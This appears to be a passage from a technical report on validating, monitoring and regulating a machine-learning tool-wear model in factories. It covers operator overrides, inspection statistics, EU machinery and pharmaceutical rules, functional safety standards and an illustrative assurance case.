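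The plant should log each model recommendation, the operator's decision and the reason for that decision. The number of overrides is hard to interpret alone. If operators never overrule the model, the model may always be right, or the operators may have stopped checking. To help tell these apart, the plant can ask operators for their own estimate on a random sample of tools before showing them the model's.

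Software can also check advice before a person sees it. *Physics-Grounded Multi-Agent Architecture* (Hoang, Matthiessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for machining titanium blades that checks whether a proposed correction to the tool path is physically plausible, stays within safety limits and has a traceable source. If not, the system revises the proposal or refers it to a person. The researchers used scans of 16 real blades but tested the corrections only in simulation, where the predicted surface error fell from around 0.01 inch to about 0.001 inch over most of the blade. This result supports a trial on a real machine, which is still necessary.

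Automatic action should begin with decisions that do little harm when they are wrong. For example, the controller could stop after the current part and request a new tool whenever predicted wear reaches the replacement threshold, while the old maximum number of parts per tool stays in force. The model can then make tool changes earlier than the old schedule, but not later, so a faulty model that always predicts 0.10 mm of wear does no more harm than that schedule. Before allowing any automatic action, engineers should disconnect a sensor, interrupt the data and restart the computer to see how the machine responds.

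### What the trenching study measured

Scaramuzza and Tamburri, whose tests of experts' beliefs appeared earlier, tested their model for burying cables only by replay. They trained it on the cables buried so far, tested it on the next one, and repeated this through the sequence of 42. They also scaled the inputs using only past cables. The model scored 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, meaning that 84 percent of the time it gave a higher probability to a moment before a load peak than to an ordinary moment.

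They then compared the model's recommended speeds with the recorded campaigns and estimated an 11 percent reduction in non-productive time. No crew followed the recommendations in a live trial. The paper describes the figure as indicative but elsewhere treats it as an actual saving in vessel hours and fuel.

A replay cannot measure this saving directly. If the model recommends slowing down at minute 10, the recorded load at minute 12 still comes from a machine that kept its speed. Any estimate of the saving therefore depends on an assumption about what the load would have been at the lower speed, which the paper does not state. The model cannot predict that load either, because speed is not among its confirmed inputs.

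Three details of the design narrow the result further:

- The program removed the first and last 200 readings of each cable, when the crew was manoeuvring. At one reading per second, this excludes more than three minutes at each end.
- The force rarely reached the limit at which the cable guide retracts, so the researchers defined a peak as a load well above its recent average. A good score for predicting such peaks is only indirect evidence about retractions.
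- One definition of a peak uses a 20-minute window centred on the reading. A live system would have to wait ten minutes before it could judge its own warning.

For the second campaign, with 11 cables in harder ground, the researchers kept the confirmed inputs unchanged, and the effects held. But the paper gives no score or false-alarm rate for that campaign and claims only that the method, not the fitted model, carries over.

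A live trial might need far more cables than either campaign had. Suppose non-productive time varies between cables with a standard deviation of 30 percent of its mean, and crews follow the model's advice on half the cables, chosen at random. An 80 percent chance of detecting an 11 percent reduction would then require about 117 cables in each half:

$$n=2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{0.30}{0.11}\right)^2\approx117.$$

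The paper's conclusion describes the system as deployed and operated, but it does not report how many limit violations, overrides or alarms occurred in live use. The display factory's learned scheduler, mentioned earlier, did run live for a year, although that trial could not isolate the effect of its rule filters. A field report on a wear model would be much more informative if it gave, for a stated period:

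- the number of machines and tools;
- violations in the raw predictions, and those left after correction;
- alarms, and how many were false;
- overrides, and how many of them inspection later supported;
- tools that wore past the limit without a warning.

### What to repeat after a change

Evidence that a model works at one site may not apply at another. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a November 2026 column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a medicine manufacturer that used a model to rate the risk of production incidents. Quality staff approved every rating. The model was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. Incident reports there lacked words such as "sterile", which the model associated with risk, so it rated every incident low or medium, including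 some that should have been rated high.

Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. Bhandari's team noticed the fault only when they compared several months of ratings by site. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that did not supply training data. Bhandari does not say how many ratings were wrong, so the case does not show how common such a fault is.

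For a wear model, the tests to repeat depend on what has changed.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New sensor | Input scaling, noise level | Compare both sensors on the same cuts; recheck the range of any proof; recalibrate the alarms; return to shadow operation |
| New tool type | Wear limit, starting value, exceptions for partial changes | Review the rules; test on whole tools of the new type; return to shadow operation for that type |
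| New workpiece material | Relation between force and wear | Test on that material; recalibrate the alarms; return to shadow operation for that material |
| New model version | Every result that depends on the model | Repeat the replay, proofs and alarm calibration; run the new version in shadow while the old one advises |
| New rule or tolerance | Violation counts, false-alarm rate | Recount violations in old logs; repeat the planted violations; retrain only if the model or its output layer uses the rule |

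Even a small change can matter. In the earlier example with 5 µm of noise, reducing the tolerance from 15 to 10 µm raises the false alarm rate from 1.7 to 7.9 percent, even though the model stays the same.

Retraining needs particular care because it can look like routine maintenance. The Bureau of Indian Standards document warns that continuous improvement gradually moves a model away from the behaviour engineers tested. A model that updates itself every night would need new evidence after each update. It is more practical to freeze each version, collect new data for the next one, and put that version through the stages again.

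Some changes happen unannounced, such as a supplier altering a tool's coating. The program can make other changes visible by storing the model version, rule version, sensor serial number and tool type with every prediction, and it can refuse to give advice for a combination that nobody has approved. Scaramuzza and Tamburri keep the definitions of their model's inputs in a version-controlled file. Their program has one mode for exploring new inputs and another that allows only inputs that have passed the tests into the working model.

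### Inspecting tools at replacement

Shadow operation shows whether predictions obey the rules, but a model that predicts half the true wear still obeys the monotonicity rule. The plant can detect this error when it replaces a tool. A technician measures the wear on the removed tool under a microscope and subtracts the model's last prediction.

Suppose the technician does this for 25 tools. On average, measured wear is 12 µm higher than predicted, and the differences have a standard deviation of 15 µm. The 95 percent interval for the average difference is

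$$12\pm2.06\times\frac{15}{\sqrt{25}}\approx12\pm6\ \text{µm},$$

so the model underestimates wear by somewhere between 6 and 18 µm. The engineer can correct the average, but individual tools vary more than that. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the next tool's measured wear will exceed its prediction by less than

$$12+1.71\times15\sqrt{1+\tfrac1{25}}\approx38\ \text{µm}$$

with a probability of 95 percent. To keep a tool below 0.30 mm with that probability, the plant should replace it when the uncorrected prediction reaches about 0.26 mm. This margin also covers the wear that accumulates between the last prediction and the removal, because the measurements include it.

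These measurements arrive late. If a tool lasts a week, a fault may stay hidden for a week, and collecting results for 25 tools from one machine takes almost six months. Combining results from several machines is faster, but an average over twelve machines can hide a bad one.

Shattered tools can also bias the sample, because they have no worn edge to measure and leaving them out makes the model look better than it is. Once the plant follows the model's advice, nearly all removed tools have about the same predicted wear, so the measurements provide little evidence about mid-life wear. Removing a few randomly chosen tools early provides that evidence. The technician should clean off any material that covers the edge and measure the wear before seeing the prediction.

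Counting the removed tools also provides a check on the record of tool changes. If the bin holds 52 worn tools after a month and the log contains 48 changes, at least four changes are missing from the log. Each missing entry could have caused a false alarm or led the program to treat a new tool as an old one.

### Which checks engineers use

Reviews of monitoring suggest that rule checks are not the main concern in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 136 works, including 36 from outside the academic literature, such as company blogs and white papers. Model performance and drift (a change in the data or in how the data relate to the correct answer) received the most attention and had the most mature tools. The responsible use of machine learning received much less attention. The review does list violations of a system's safety constraints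 among the problems that monitoring should catch.

True values are often missing in operation, so many systems monitor drift in the inputs or predictions instead of measuring accuracy. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and point out that this approach is weak because some shifts are harmless and some failures cause no detectable shift. Their categories of monitoring apply to the wear model as follows.

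| Check | Use on the wear model | Example of what it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Finds missing readings and wrong units | A sensor that reads 10 percent low |
| Drift detection | Notices that forces have risen over a month | Whether worn tools or harder steel caused the rise |
| Detection of unusual inputs | Flags a cutting speed far outside the training data | A wrong prediction at a familiar speed |
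| Performance monitoring | Compares predictions with inspected tools | A fault since the last inspection |
| Validation of the outcome | Counts scrapped parts and broken tools | A fault that has not yet done damage |

None of these checks directly tests whether predicted wear has fallen, as the wear rule does. Informal rules are already common. Leest and colleagues report that engineers often write them from individual judgment, such as an alert when some share changes by more than ten percent, and record them only in chat messages or personal notes. When the engineer leaves, nobody knows why the threshold is ten percent. Poorly chosen thresholds also produce so many alerts that staff stop responding. A plant can avoid some of these problems by listing each rule with its reason, conditions, tolerance and owner.

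Leest and colleagues also warn that overall figures can hide failures in a small part of the data, which is a reason to report alarms and errors separately for each machine, tool type and material. Both reviews cover machine learning in general, so they do not show how often factories use each check.

### Machinery law in the European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 sets health and safety requirements that machines must meet before a manufacturer sells them or anyone puts them into service. As of December 2026, it does not yet apply. It will replace the current directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe.

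The Machinery Regulation's detailed requirements for AI do not exist yet. In July 2026, the European Union passed a law that moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery from the AI Act, its general law on AI, into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write these requirements, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the AI Act's demands, which include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Until specific machinery standards exist, a manufacturer whose high-risk AI meets the standards under the AI Act may presume that the AI also meets the machinery requirements. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no harmonised AI standards were available under the Machinery Regulation.

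A wear model that only advises on tool changes will usually fall outside the high-risk category. The official text, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a safety component to include any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. It excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation or quality control, where this is unrelated to safety. Classification therefore depends on what happens when the advice is wrong. The exclusion probably applies if a worn tool would only spoil a part. If the tool could break and injure someone, and the plant relies on the model to prevent this, calling the model advisory does not exempt it.

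A safety component is high-risk only if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but six categories need an outside body (Baker McKenzie, 2025). These include safety components that use machine learning, have fully or partly self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function.

### Functional safety standards

Functional safety concerns the systems that keep a machine safe when something goes wrong, such as an interlock that stops the spindle when someone opens the door. The 2024 edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, was still current in August 2026. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

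The report sorts AI by its role. Levels A and B cover AI that works inside a safety system or helps engineers develop one. Levels C and D apply to models outside it:

- **Level C:** the model is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
- **Level D:** the model has no effect on any safety function, because engineers have separated it sufficiently and controlled its behaviour.

An advisory wear model could belong to level C or level D. Suppose the machine's guard fails to contain a broken tool once in 1,000 breakages. If tools break twice a year, the expected number of dangerous events is 0.002 per year. If the model's advice keeps tools in use longer and they break six times a year, the number rises to 0.006, even with the same guard. The report gives a similar example for level C, in which an AI technique changes how often a safety system has to act. To claim level D,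 the plant would need evidence that the model's advice cannot change how often the guard has to contain a broken tool, for instance because a separate limit on tool life remains in force.

The level determines what evidence the report suggests. At level D, engineers can apply existing safety standards to the surrounding system, and the model may keep learning during operation. At level C, the model should learn only during development. If existing standards cannot fully cover the model, as is likely for a deep neural network, engineers need additional requirements and tests. For some models, no known methods are sufficient, according to the report.

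To show that a limit holds, engineers first define the properties they want in data collection, training and inference. They then choose methods for each property and derive acceptance criteria, such as a maximum uncertainty. They can present the overall argument as an assurance case.

A newer series, TS 22440, is to contain requirements, which the 2024 report lacks. According to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Artificial intelligence*, the first part covers AI inside safety functions, ordinary safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI for developing safety functions. For a purely advisory model, the most relevant of these is the ordinary safety function, which protects people if the advice is wrong. DIN still listed the first part as a project in May 2026. The third part, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026,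 according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Engineers should check for a final text before citing the series.

### The draft rules for making medicines

The EU's draft Annex 22 would add rules on AI to its guidelines for medicine manufacturing. A consultation in 2025 drew about 1,300 comments, and EMA, the EU's medicines agency, held a workshop on the draft on 30 June and 1 July 2026. The annex was still a draft on 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column, and the EU expected a final text by the end of that year.

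The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, and says others should not be used in these critical applications. Some of this may change, because EMA reported that the consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI.

These rules also apply when a model's output is only advice. For example, suppose a model predicts the moisture of a powder and shows an operator when to stop the dryer. Someone who knows the process would have to approve the acceptance criteria before testing, and the model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. The plant would therefore need to measure how well operators do without the model. Staff would also have to review which inputs drive the predictions, and the model could mark uncertain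 cases as "undecided".

The draft allows a plant to test an advisory model less thoroughly if the operator takes on more responsibility. The plant must then describe that responsibility, train the operator, monitor how consistently the operator performs, and keep records. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output. Bhandari considers this the harder option, because most teams have more experience testing software than showing that a person reviews consistently. At the packaging site, for example, people approved every wrong rating.

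### An assurance case for the wear model

An assurance case is a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. Suppose a plant wants to show that fewer than 5 percent of tools wear past 0.30 mm if operators replace each tool when model version 7 predicts that its wear has reached 0.26 mm. The claim covers twelve named machines, one tool type and one steel. The evidence below is invented, except for the study of twelve tools in the first row.

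| | Supporting claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wear never falls while a tool stays in the machine | Measured wear rose steadily on twelve turning tools; an expert reviewed the exceptions | This plant's milling tools behave the same way |
| 2 | More force at the same feed never lowers predicted wear | A solver's proof for version 7 | Inputs stay in the proven range, with the same scaling |
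| 3 | Fewer than 1 percent of tools have a serious fall in predicted wear | None on 299 tools in shadow operation | Future tools resemble those 299 |
| 4 | The runtime check catches most serious falls | It caught 98 percent of planted 30 µm falls | Noise stays near 5 µm |
| 5 | Predictions are close enough to true wear | Inspection of 25 removed tools | Errors near 0.26 mm resemble those at the wear levels inspected |
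| 6 | Operators act on the advice in time | One of 100 tools passed 0.30 mm during advisory use | Crews continue to work as they did in the trial |

The last row is the most direct evidence for the overall claim. With one tool in 100 past the limit, the 95 percent upper confidence bound is about 4.7 percent, just below the target. With two, the bound would be about 6.2 percent and the case would fail, even though the first five rows would be unchanged.

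Claims 2 to 4 cannot replace the inspections. A model that always predicts 0.10 mm would satisfy claims 2 and 3, and the check in claim 4 would never fire. The claims still help the plant notice a fault between inspections, and a violation can reveal that an assumption elsewhere in the table has failed.

The case should also record doubts about its evidence. The evidence for claim 1 comes from turning, so a cautious engineer would measure some of the plant's own milling tools at several stages of wear. The 100 tools used to support claim 6 may all come from the day shift, in which case the night shift needs its own trial.

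The assumptions also show which evidence is no longer valid after a change. If a technician replaces the force sensor with a different type, only claim 1 is unaffected. The proof of claim 2 still applies if the scaled inputs mean the same as before, but claims 3 to 6 need new data because they are based on measurements with the old sensor. If the engineer changes only the tolerance of the runtime check, repeating the test with planted violations is enough to support claim 4 again, but the engineer also needs to recalibrate the false-alarm rate before operators see the alarms again.
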